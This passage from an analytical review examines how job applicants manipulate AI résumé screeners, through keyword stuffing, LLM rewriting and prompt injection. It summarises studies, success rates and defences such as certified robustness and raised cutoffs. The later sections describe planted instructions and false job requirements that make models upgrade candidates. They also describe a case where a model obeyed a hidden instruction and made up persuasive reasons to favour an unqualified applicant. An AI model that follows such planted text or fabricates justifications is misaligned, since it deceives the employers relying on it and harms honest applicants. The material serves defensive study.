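The average limit is tighter when several applicants inject text. Take N equally good candidates in random order, of whom k inject. On average, each starts at place (N + 1)/2. The best the injectors can do as a group is to fill places 1 to k, where the average place is (k + 1)/2, so their mean gain is at most (N − k)/2. The other candidates then fill the remaining places and lose k/2 on average. For ten candidates, the limits are:

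| Injectors | Largest mean gain per injector | Largest mean loss per honest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1.0 place | 4.0 places |
| 10 | 0 | No honest candidates left |

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ranked ten résumés in one prompt. For a given number of résumés with injected text, they tried every possible combination, so these limits apply to their averages. When the résumés were equal and only one carried the text, its mean gain on DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 4.2 places, or 92% of the maximum. The mean gain shrank towards zero as more résumés carried the text, and the researchers concluded that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is widespread.

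Even if a model obeyed every injection, the mean gain would fall from 4.5 places with one injector to 1.0 with eight, so a smaller gain does not prove that injections work less well. Dividing the measured gain by the maximum makes the two cases comparable. Gains of 4.05 places with one injector and 0.9 with eight are both 90% of the maximum. Over the same range, the average loss for each honest candidate could grow from half a place to four.

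The success rate, here the share of injectors who rise, is better evidence of resistance. Suppose eight of ten candidates inject and the model moves all eight to the top in their original order. On average, a third of the injectors were already ahead of both honest candidates and do not rise. The other two thirds do, so the success rate would be 67%. Baxi and colleagues report that the success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 approached zero when about this share of candidates injected. The model probably did respond less to the text when most résumés contained it, though the falling rank gain alone could not have shown this.

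Weaker candidates also have more room to rise. If five stronger résumés fill the top half of a list of ten, an injector from the weaker five starts at place 8 on average and can gain seven places, while one from the stronger five starts at place 3 on average and can gain only two. A larger gain for weaker candidates may therefore reflect only where they started.

### Places on a shortlist

Most employers interview only a few applicants, so with a shortlist of ten, rising from 11th to 10th place can matter more than rising from 200th to 12th. If k applicants use prompt injection and the shortlist has K places, they can displace at most min(k, K) honest applicants, because each injector can take only one place. On a shortlist of ten, three injectors can displace at most three people, and fifty can displace at most ten.

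Suppose 200 equally good applicants compete for those ten places, so each has a 5% chance. If three of them inject successfully, the other 197 compete for seven places and their chance falls to 3.6%. Once ten or more succeed, honest applicants have no chance. An injector is certain of a place if up to ten people inject, but has a 20% chance if fifty do and only 5% if everyone does. The last honest applicant would still gain by injecting too, because her chance would rise from zero to 5%. This calculation leaves out the risk that the employer discovers the text.

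If an employer interviews everyone above a fixed score, applicants who use prompt injection don't take interview places from others. But they add to the number of people the recruiter must interview, and honest applicants may lose out later.

### How many other résumés the text can affect

How much injected text can affect other candidates depends on which résumés share a prompt. The following comparison shows this for 200 applicants and one attacker.

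| Method | Model calls that include her résumé | What her text can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Each résumé alone | 1 of 200 | Her own score |
| Every pair, in both orders | 398 of 39,800 | The results of her own comparisons |
| Batches of ten | 1 of 20 | The order of all ten résumés in her batch |
| One shared prompt | 1 of 1 | The order of all 200 résumés |

When the model scores each résumé separately, honest applicants keep their order relative to each other, and each falls by at most one place per attacker.

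Pairwise comparison gives an attacker slightly more influence. Suppose each pair meets once and the employer ranks people by wins. Applicant A has 121 wins, including one over the attacker, and applicant B has 120 and lost to the attacker. If the attacker's text makes her win every comparison, A drops to 120 and ties with B. A second attacker who would otherwise have lost to A and beaten B would put B ahead, even though the prompt comparing A with B contained no planted text. An employer that uses a knockout tournament to save money is more exposed, since one manipulated result can eliminate a strong applicant.

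When ten résumés are scored separately, one attacker can produce at most ten different rankings, one for each place she might take. When all ten share a prompt, the model could in principle return any of the 3,628,800 possible orders in response to her text, so she could push down a particular rival or change which honest candidates make the shortlist. The limit of min(k, K) then applies only to the places that injectors take for themselves. Putting fewer résumés in each prompt reduces the number of people one text can affect.

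### From a pass to a job

An applicant who passes the automated screen must still get through the later stages of hiring to receive a job offer. The percentages in the example below are invented, and each applies only to people who reached that stage.

| Applicant | Passes screen | Passes human review | Gets the job after interview | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, honest résumé | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
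| Unqualified, manipulated résumé | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Qualified, honest résumé | 40% | 60% | 25% | 6% |
| Qualified, manipulated résumé | 80% | 60% | 25% | 12% |

When the unqualified applicant's manipulated résumé passes the automated screen, it leads to a job only 2% of the time. Manipulation still makes her eight times as likely to be hired, because the later stages reduce her chances with and without manipulation by the same factor. They reduce her advantage only if they catch the manipulation. If the recruiter rejects half of the manipulated résumés that would otherwise pass review, her chance of being hired falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. A recruiter who trusts high scores may instead increase her advantage. If 40% of the manipulated résumés that reach the recruiter pass review, her chance rises to 3.2%.

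Interviews also don't help honest applicants whom the screen has already rejected. They do little to stop a qualified applicant who cheats, since she can do the job and may well pass the interview.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) similarly tracks manipulated documents through a product-recommendation system. It measures how many pass the first search, how many reach the top five after a second ranking, and how often the product appears in the final answer's top three. Some attacks still worked at the final stage. But every stage is software, so the results are little help in predicting how a recruiter who opens the original file would respond. Baxi and colleagues did not model shortlists or human review, and their rank gains can't be converted into a chance of being hired.

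### When the employer raises the cutoff

An employer that expects padding can demand a higher score. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse this as a game between a Jury, here the employer, and a Contestant, here the applicant. The Jury first publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant then decides whether to change her features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so she gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and she makes the change only if it costs less than that. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for her original features.

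They solved the game for what they call separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

For example, suppose each set of features takes a certain amount of effort to attain. Moving to a set that takes more effort requires only the difference, and moving to one that takes less requires none. The Jury then needs only a cutoff on the amount of effort, set high enough to allow for the changes people will make.

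Suppose a screen gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and applicants who honestly score at least 60 are qualified. Each extra point takes 0.25 units of effort, and applicants will spend 1.75 units but not 2, so they add at most seven points. With the cutoff at 60, everyone from 53 upwards passes, including unqualified people. If the employer raises the cutoff to 67, an applicant at 60 can still reach it, but one at 59 would need eight more points and gives up, so the screen is accurate again. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a smaller example in which moving the cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

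Screening with the new cutoff is accurate only if every qualified applicant who would otherwise fall below it pads her résumé. An applicant with 63 points who adds nothing is now rejected, while one with 60 who adds seven points of keywords passes.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that a rule should be judged by its social burden as well as its accuracy for the employer. The social burden is the average minimum cost to qualified people of passing the rule. If five qualified applicants have honest scores of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 80, the burden is zero at a cutoff of 60. At a cutoff of 67, they need 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0 more points, which cost 4.0 in total, so the burden is 0.8 per applicant.

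Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly general conditions, chiefly that a better-looking application always takes more effort to produce. Any cutoff that is more accurate for the employer than the one it would choose if nobody gamed the system also increases the social burden. They suggest that institutions choose a cutoff between the two extremes, or raise it gradually as people learn to game it.

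The burden may also fall unequally. If each point costs one group 0.50 instead of 0.25, its members will add at most three points, so those who start at 60 or 62 no longer reach 67, even though they are qualified. Groups can also start with different scores. In one of the paper's examples, a screen that counts grammatical errors in job applications may make a qualified non-native speaker look careless. The researchers also examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under their assumed costs, raising the cutoff always widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

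The theoretical results depend heavily on the assumed costs of changing features. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs unrealistic because they make switching between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. Rewriting a Java résumé for a Python job takes work, and so does the reverse. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the search for a global optimum as intractable. But an employer may not need the best rule. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the classifier built by Hardt's team did better than a standard one even when its assumed costs were only roughly correct and there was little gaming.

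The theory suits keyword padding better than prompt injection. If one hidden line can lift any résumé to 100 with almost no effort, no cutoff separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The employer then has to make the line riskier to add or rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work test. For example, if a pass is worth 2 to the applicant, being caught carries a penalty of 30 on the same scale, and the employer detects one hidden line in ten, the expected penalty is 3, so the line is not worth adding.

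Applicants also rarely know the cutoff, although the game assumes they do. Hardt's team warn against relying on this secrecy because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as in model extraction.

### Guarantees against small changes

A screening model has certified robustness if a proof shows that no change within a stated set can alter its decision. The proof can be simple when the inputs are numbers. For example, a linear scorer might add 0.5 to the log-odds for each year of experience. If an applicant can overstate her experience by at most half a year and can change nothing else, she gains at most 0.25. An applicant whose accurate score is more than 0.25 below the cutoff is therefore certain to fail.

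Free text has no standard measure of a small change, comparable to half a year in a numeric field. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and twenty words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ combinations. Some small changes should also affect the score. "Registered nurse" states a qualification that "nurse" does not, so a screen whose score never changed with a single word would miss evidence it needs. A certificate can therefore cover only a specified set of changes, and an applicant can make changes outside that set.

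*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early certificate for search engines, which guarantees that no document outside the top K can enter it through synonym swaps from a known list. The method replaces a document's score with the average score of many randomly reworded copies. Each swap leaves many of the possible copies unchanged, which limits how far the average can move. If each swap leaves 90% of the possible replacement words in common, five swaps can raise a score by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and twenty by at most 0.88. The certificate holds only when the score gap between places K and K + 1 is larger than this maximum rise. The averaging also made ordinary rankings worse, lowering mean reciprocal rank from 0.443 to 0.364.

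A more recent method, *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives a limit that holds for any replacement words. It averages the scores of many copies of a passage, each with most of its words randomly hidden. A copy that hides every altered word is identical to a copy of the original, so the alterations can't affect its score. Suppose a passage has 58 words and each copy leaves six visible. If three words are altered, 72% of copies show none of them, so the average score can rise by at most 0.28. If 17 words are altered, or about 30%, only 11% of copies are unaffected and the limit is 0.89.

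Liu and colleagues claim to certify over 20% of top-ten documents against changes to 30% of their content. But their printed formula also divides the limit by the number of ways to choose the visible words, about 40 million in this example. Their proof does not justify this division, so the 20% figure needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

Both certificates also assume that the document's length stays the same. They compare texts position by position, so inserting one word at the top of a 500-word résumé can count as hundreds of changes. To test keyword stuffing, Liu's team added words at the beginning and cut the same amount of text from the end, but an applicant can add a hidden line without deleting anything.

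No published certificate appears to cover a large language model that ranks résumés. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that guarantees are harder to prove for large language models than for smaller ones, and that they often require more computing and make the model less useful. In hiring, if an employer used 100 masked copies of each résumé, 200 applicants would take 20,000 model calls instead of 200, and many of the copies would hide qualifications the employer wanted to check.

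## Experiments with added keywords and rewritten résumés

In a good-word attack, which Lowd and Meek studied in 2005, a spammer keeps the sales message and adds words that are common in ordinary mail, which moves the filter's score towards "legitimate". An applicant who adds terms from the job advert does much the same. The added terms work because the scorer counts them as evidence, not because they give the software instructions. The applicant's task is easier than the spammer's, because the employer publishes most of the rewarded words in the advert, while the spammer must discover which words the filter rewards.

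### Keywords and embedding scores

Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021) measured how far added keywords can move a résumé in a ranking in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*. They collected 100 real computer-science résumés and 50 adverts for computer-science jobs from the job site Indeed. For each advert, they ranked all the résumés, altered one and ranked them again, repeating this for every résumé.

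The scorer used the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018, to turn each text into 512 numbers, and ranked résumés by cosine similarity to the advert. In the main experiment, the attacker knows the encoder and can run it herself, but never sees the other résumés. She deletes each word of the advert in turn and measures how similar the shortened advert is to the full one. The words whose removal lowers the similarity most contribute most to the advert's embedding, and she keeps the top fifty. She then adds each of these to her own résumé, one at a time, and sorts them by how similar the result is to the advert. This second step matters because a word can be central to the advert and still add little to a résumé that already covers the subject.

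On average, the altered résumé rose 16 places out of 100. Samadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with TF-IDF, an older method that weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in other texts, without regard to meaning. They also tried phrases of two or three neighbouring words from the advert. Their mean gains, in places, included these:

| Scorer | Items added | Single words | Two-word phrases | Three-word phrases |
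|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | 10 | 12 | 21 | 25 |
| Sentence encoder | 20 | 18 | 29 | 33 |
| TF-IDF | 10 | 48 | 32 | 37 |

A simplified example shows why exact matching is so easy to exploit. Suppose an advert has four terms of equal weight, and a résumé has sixteen terms, two of which match. The cosine similarity is 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25. Adding one of the missing terms raises it to 3/(2 × √17) = 0.36, and adding both raises it to 0.47, nearly double the original score.

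In a pool of 100, a single attacker can gain at most 49.5 places on average, so a gain of 48 means that ten well-chosen words put almost any résumé at or near the top. The overall average for TF-IDF was lower, about 25 places, probably because it includes tests with only one or two added words.

Longer phrases gained more places partly because they added more words. The researchers attribute the advantage to the encoder's sensitivity to word order, but ten three-word phrases contain three times as many words as ten single keywords. The difference is small at equal length, where twenty single words gained 18 places and ten two-word phrases gained 21. Adding more text also eventually stopped helping, since fifty two-word phrases gained slightly fewer places than twenty did.

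Samadi's team trained a neural network to suggest words for an attacker who does not know how the scorer works. The network's suggestions raised the acceptance rate from 20% to about 100% against a target that used simple rules, such as whether a résumé contained "python". This is unsurprising when one word can decide the result. For the ranking target, the researchers trained the network on word lists they had produced with full knowledge of the encoder, so that experiment shows little about what an outsider could learn from rankings alone.

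The encoder is now old, and the gains in rank can't be carried over to a current embedding model. The basic design is still in use, though. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) studies a hiring pipeline based on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. An embedding model retrieves résumés for a job, and a language model then summarises them. In such a pipeline, a résumé with a low similarity score may never reach the language model.

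### Query words and language models

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice when a keyword has nothing to do with the text around it. They studied web search, where companies and researchers use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 rated passages on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

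The researchers first made passages of 100 random words and added the query, either whole at one point or with its words scattered. None of the passages answered the query, so the correct label was always 0. When asked for a number without an explanation, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the passages containing the whole query as perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors when the query's words were scattered, or when the prompt asked for an explanation or a more detailed assessment.

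Alaofi's team also ran a second test that is closer to hiring. They added the query to real passages that both a human judge and the model had already labelled irrelevant. These passages were at least on a related subject, like a résumé from a neighbouring occupation, and adding the query caused more errors across the models than it had with the nonsense passages. GPT-4 usually raised their rating only to 1, "related". GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the test, made few errors on nonsense passages but was less reliable on real ones.

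Overall accuracy figures can hide this weakness. GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with each other. But the passages it wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. An employer who checks only how often a screening model agrees with recruiters could miss the same pattern.

The researchers also preceded each passage with a sentence claiming that it contained the exact answer. Most of the larger models ignored this claim when the passage was nonsense, and it generally caused fewer errors than the query words did. For a job applicant, calling herself a perfect match may similarly be less useful than repeating the advert's terms, though a search query of a few words is a much simpler standard than a job description. Mu and colleagues have since tested invisible keywords on résumés, along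 with planted instructions.

### Résumés rewritten by a language model

Many applicants now have a language model rewrite their whole résumé, which changes far more words than keyword stuffing. Employers usually allow it, and career advisers recommend it. The rewritten text is visible to everyone, but it can still raise the résumé's score without adding any qualifications.

One reason is that screening models favour text written by language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had several models write a new one from the rest. They then showed a model its own summary and the human one and asked which was stronger. They told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the middle range of the human summaries, so that length would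 not decide the result.

Xu and colleagues measure bias as the share of pairs in which a model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the human one. GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, meaning that it picked its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%. This estimate adjusts for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and sentence structure. The other large models had biases between 67% and 80%, while the small Mistral-7B had 28% and the smallest model tested had none. In a separate check, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where human judges preferred the original.

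The term "self-preference" may be too narrow, because the bias was much smaller when the alternative text came from another language model. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 15.5% over LLaMA's and 12% over GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were the standard of quality. Applicants therefore seem to get most of the advantage from using any capable model, and less from guessing which one the employer uses.

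Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The paper usually reports differences in selection rates. If the 60% figure is such a difference, the model's versions filled an average of 3.5 of the four places; if it is a ratio, they filled about 2.5.

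The pairwise test exaggerates how much wording would matter in complete applications. The evaluator was given two summaries of the same person and no job advert, so it had little except style to judge by. In a real pool, candidates also differ in experience and skills, and those differences could outweigh the wording.

Instructing the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and LLaMA's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote between the main model and two smaller ones reduced the bias further, to 30% and 23%. But the two smaller models can outvote the main model, so an employer would need to check that the vote still selects the better candidate.

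### Unequal tools

If rewriting helps, applicants with better tools have an advantage. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) told eight language models to improve résumés from the technology sector without adding facts. They scored the rewritten résumés with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job advert.

For a product manager's job, rewriting résumés with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of people from other occupations until they were indistinguishable from those of qualified applicants with unaltered résumés. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 made little difference on average. Some résumés scored lower after the rewrite, and a second rewrite with the same model changed little.

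The last observation suggested a remedy, the two-ticket scheme. The employer has its own language model rewrite every résumé it receives, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. This mainly helps applicants who wrote their résumés themselves, since those who already used a good model gain little from another rewrite.

The effect on the gap follows from a short calculation. Take a résumé that would fail without rewriting. Let a be the probability that it still fails after the better-equipped applicant's rewrite, b the same probability for the other applicant, and h the probability that it fails after the employer's rewrite. With one version, the gap in their chances of passing is b − a. With two versions, an applicant fails only if both fail, so the gap is

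bh − ah = h(b − a)

If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and h is 0.5, their chances rise from 60% and 20% to 80% and 60%, and the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20. This assumes that the employer's rewrite succeeds independently of the applicant's, and that the employer can keep the same cutoff. If the employer's model is stronger than anything applicants use, it may also lift unqualified people over the cutoff, and the employer then has to raise the cutoff.

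Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and managers. They randomly gave half of the applicants GPT-4o and the other half a weaker model or none, and set the cutoff to keep out as many unqualified applicants as possible. The gap below is the acceptance rate for qualified applicants with GPT-4o minus the rate for qualified applicants without it, in percentage points.

| Job | Tool for the other half | Qualified accepted, one version | Gap | Qualified accepted, two versions | Gap |
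|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | None | 22% | 27 | 38% | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 15 | 30% | 8 |
| Product manager | None | 11% | 10 | 14% | 5 |
| Product manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 9 | 11% | 8 |

In the first row, a rate of 22% and a gap of 27 points mean that the screen accepted about 35% of qualified designers with GPT-4o and about 9% of those without it. The scheme nearly closed that gap, but narrowed the gap for product managers much less. When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was at most four points even without the scheme. In the best case, the screen still rejected 62% of qualified designers, so unequal tools explain only some of its wrong rejections.

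### Where tailoring ends and manipulation begins

Samadi and colleagues define their attack as adding words to a document to improve its rank. They also cite Indeed's advice on tailoring a résumé to a job description, and an applicant who follows that advice fits their definition of an attacker. A useful distinction between tailoring a résumé and attacking the model has to depend on something other than the wish to rank higher.

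One view is that rewording a résumé is acceptable as long as it stays true. If the back-end engineer replaces "unit and integration tests" with the advert's phrase, "automated testing", her score from a keyword counter becomes more accurate. People have always chosen their words for the recruiter, and an employer who scores by keyword can hardly complain when applicants use the keywords. A ban on tailoring would mainly put the applicants who obey it at a disadvantage.

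The opposing view is that text written for the scorer is manipulation whenever it raises the score without telling the employer anything new. The rewritten résumés in the experiment by Cohen's team were supposed to contain no new facts, and the researchers found none in the sample they checked, yet unqualified people rose to the level of qualified ones. On this view, if a true résumé can mislead the scorer that badly, truthfulness alone doesn't protect the employer or the other applicants.

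That second test is hard to apply because it depends on the scorer. The engineer's change of phrase would be manipulation if the scorer were a language model that already understood her original wording, but a fair correction if it were a keyword counter, and she doesn't know which one the employer uses. Cohen and colleagues offer a more practical distinction between style, such as grammar and vocabulary, and what they call fundamental features, such as skills, degrees and years of experience. An applicant may change the style, but she is lying if she changes the fundamental features without a basis in fact.

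Concealment needs its own rule. Every item in a hidden list of skills may be true, but the recruiter can't see the list that the software reads, and so can't judge whether it is plausible or ask about it. The most workable rule is that added text must be both true and visible. This permits rewriting by a language model, and leaves the employer to deal with applicants having unequal tools. The rule doesn't settle every case. An applicant who took one weekend course in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, can truthfully list it under "skills" and still give the wrong impression. Visible praise such as "exceptionally well-qualified", which Baxi and colleagues found could raise a résumé's rank, is an opinion and can't easily be called false.

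### A true skill and a false one in the same words

A filter that receives only the text cannot reliably enforce the rule that claims must be true. It must give the same result to two applicants who submit the same words, even if only one of them has the skill.

Suppose 100 résumés describe experience with a payroll program in identical terms, and 80 of the applicants have it. The filter can pass all 100, including 20 false claims, or reject all 100, including 80 honest people. Choosing at random would not separate the two groups any better. The filter can improve only if honest and dishonest applicants tend to write differently.

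The rest of a résumé sometimes shows that an added keyword is false. A skill that appears in a list but in none of the jobs is weaker evidence than one tied to a project, and a claim of ten years' experience with a five-year-old product is impossible. But a person who learned a program in an evening class may also have no job to attach it to, and a dishonest applicant can invent a project. A language model can help compare the listed skills with the jobs, but it can just as easily write the invented project. Software can detect that text is hidden, but not whether it is true.

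The same limit applies to tests of whether a screening model works. When Roy and colleagues added preferred qualifications to synthetic résumés, they counted a higher score as the correct response. The applicants did not exist, so the qualifications were true by definition. The score would have risen just as much if a real applicant had made up the same lines, and a model that didn't raise it would underrate honest applicants with those qualifications.

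### Parsers, searches and checks on claims

In the experiments on résumés, the researchers supplied text directly to a scorer, but an employer's parser may drop an added word or merge it with a duplicate. A three-word phrase that raised an embedding score in Samadi's test might reach an employer's scorer as three separate skills. The rewritten summaries in Xu's test could lose their advantage if the parser passed on only job titles, dates and skills. But a résumé with a clearer layout could gain more than these experiments measured, because the parser would make fewer mistakes.

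Recruiters can also search stored applications by keyword. If a recruiter filters for "Kubernetes", a résumé without the word does not appear, whatever its overall score, and a single mention is enough to include it. Adding the word could therefore help an applicant far more than any average change in rank, but it does not help if the recruiter never runs the search, or opens the résumé and finds no sign that the applicant has used Kubernetes.

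The experiments also didn't involve checking whether the résumés' claims were true. Employers can distinguish between two applicants with identical résumés by contacting a reference, verifying a licence number or supervising an hour of work, but these checks take time, so employers tend to save them for people who have already passed the screen.

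## Experiments with prompt injection against language-model screeners

Unlike keyword stuffing, prompt injection can change the model's task. If the model treats a command planted in an application as part of its instructions, the applicant doesn't need to look qualified.

### Why a model may obey the text it is judging

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and an instruction in a résumé reaches the model in the same form as one from the employer. Many interfaces let the employer put its rules in a separate system message, and some developers train their models to give that message priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so text in the résumé can still override it.

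The two sources are especially hard to keep apart in screening. Roy and colleagues point out that a screener must interpret the candidate's evidence but has no authority to change the hiring rule. The model should accept the back-end engineer's "unit and integration tests" as automated testing but ignore a line in her résumé that says the employer has waived the testing requirement. Both statements appear in the same document and concern the same requirement, and the model can't distinguish them by their grammar.

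Training against harmful output gives little protection because, as Mu and colleagues note, a manipulated assessment doesn't break any content rule.

Planted text can also contain false evidence instead of an instruction. If it adds an invented job, the model can follow the employer's instructions exactly and still return the wrong answer. A success rate may therefore combine cases where the model followed a planted instruction with cases where it relied on false evidence, and the two need different remedies.

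### Four kinds of planted text

Mu and colleagues tested both. They took 150 job–candidate pairs from their simulated job market and had nine models, in twelve configurations, grade each pair as no match, potential match or strong match. They instructed the models to give only the grade. They then planted text at the beginning or end of the profile's "About" section, in fields such as the candidate's name, or at the end of the résumé. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the grade by at least one level.

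The instruction attack was a single line, labelled as an instruction, stating that the candidate matched the job well. The keyword attack repeated terms that a program had picked out of the job description. The experience attack put those terms into an invented job and added a claim that the candidate met every requirement. The last attack planted easier job requirements that opened the post to people with no experience, and left the candidate's qualifications unchanged.

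The success rates below are averages over the four positions, in per cent.

| Model and setting | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Altered job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B distilled version | 29.9 | 18.5 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5 | 22.5 | 46.2 | 81.2 |
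| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23.3 | 14.3 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6 | 82.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Altered requirements had the highest rate in nine of the twelve configurations, and keywords had the lowest in ten. Keywords did better in the web-search experiments by Alaofi and colleagues, probably because a job description, unlike a short query, also includes requirements for seniority and years of work, which a list of terms doesn't meet.

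The four attacks differ in more than their type. The altered-requirements text is much longer than the instruction line, repeats its point in several forms, and includes direct orders to grade every applicant as a strong match, so it mixes data injection with instruction injection. The so-called instruction attack mostly asserts that the candidate is good, which makes it closer to descriptive injection. The 97.5% for GPT-4o mini could therefore come from the false requirements, the orders or the repetition. The prompt's order may also have helped, because the candidate's profile follows the real job description and the model could treat planted requirements as an update to it.

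The raw success rates also depend on how many candidates could rise at all, since nobody can move above a strong match. Mu and colleagues report the ordinary grades that three models gave a set of 463 pairs. Qwen3 8B without reasoning graded 19% of them as strong matches, so an attack could succeed on at most about 81%. Altered requirements succeeded on 81.2%, or practically every candidate who could rise. The distilled DeepSeek model graded 34% as strong matches and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1%. Altered requirements had similar success rates on these two models, 52.9% and 50.8%, but they raised about 80% of the candidates who had room to rise with DeepSeek's model and about 51% with Gemini. These shares are estimates, because the 463 pairs may differ from the test pairs.

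#### Reasoning before the answer

Mu and colleagues found that attacks usually succeeded less often when a model wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. On GPT-5 mini, the success rate fell from about 95% at minimal effort to about 20% at high effort. The other models changed much less. Averaged over all attacks, the rate fell from 46% to 35% on Qwen3 8B and from 30.0% to 28.5% on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. But on GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate for invented experience rose from 21.3% to 28.7% at high effort. The settings may have differed in more than effort, because the paper describes the high settings as using more advanced prompting, although it says elsewhere that all models shared one prompt.

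A small case study, *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), shows that reasoning can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Wirth gave a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B a vacancy for a data scientist and three invented CVs. Both versions recommended a candidate with a PhD in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid an instruction in the weakest CV, that of a business graduate whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him instead.

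The standard version made up experience with Python, which a recruiter could disprove by reading the CV. The reasoning version wrote that he would fit best into the Mannheim office as a native German speaker and that the PhD candidate's research was narrowly focused, which is harder to disprove. But it had also written in its reasoning that it needed to make him look good and the others look bad, so an employer that kept and checked this text could have caught the attack. When Wirth used a longer instruction with absurd arguments, the reasoning version's final letter revealed that it was presenting a weakness as a strength.

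Wirth reports no success rates and says the results demonstrate a possible risk. The results are compatible with the lower rates that Mu and colleagues found, since a model can resist injections more often and still produce more convincing arguments when one succeeds. They also confirm a danger of putting several candidates in one prompt, because text in one CV changed the model's output about another applicant.

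### Would harmless text have raised the grades too?

At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini upgraded between 82% and nearly 100% of candidates, whichever attack the researchers used. GPT-4o mini, by comparison, responded to keywords 6.6% of the time and to altered requirements 97.5% of the time. Since a bare list of skills worked about as well as an order on the GPT-5 models, the cause may be something all four attacks share, such as extra text in an unusual format, or a difference in how the researchers ran the unaltered résumés.

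Inserting neutral text of the same length and format as the attacks, about the weather for example, would help to settle this. If 90% of candidates still moved up, the content of the attacks could not be the main reason. Mu and colleagues report no such control.

They suggest instead that the cause is GPT-5's safety training, which is based on whether an answer is harmful. A hiring grade is harmless, so the model still helps whoever is steering it. But attacks on the same model, GPT-5 mini, succeeded only about 20% of the time at high effort, so the training could be at most part of the explanation.

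The low rates also need a control. The researchers used each model's default temperature, which usually lets answers vary between runs, and they do not report repeating the baseline. Suppose 30% of pairs are so close to a boundary between grades that the model picks either side at random. In a quarter of those cases, it would give the lower grade first and the higher grade second, so 7.5% of all pairs would count as successes without any attack. That is higher than the 6.6% keyword rate for GPT-4o mini. Random drops in grade would not offset these rises, because the measure counts only rises.

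The planted text also differed from hidden text in a real application. Mu and colleagues wrote web-page markup into the profile and passed all of it to the model as characters, including the tags that make text invisible in a browser. Some passages carried a label describing them as hidden. White text in a PDF usually reaches the model as plain words with no trace of its colour, which removes a warning sign and could make the attack more effective. But a parser might also drop the text, and the experiment did not include one.

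### Candidates whom every annotator rejected

A raised grade is a mistake only if the original grade was right, and people often disagree about who suits a job. Mu and colleagues asked three annotators with experience of hiring for software and machine-learning jobs to grade 61 pairs. All three agreed for only 25 of the pairs on whether the candidate was a match.

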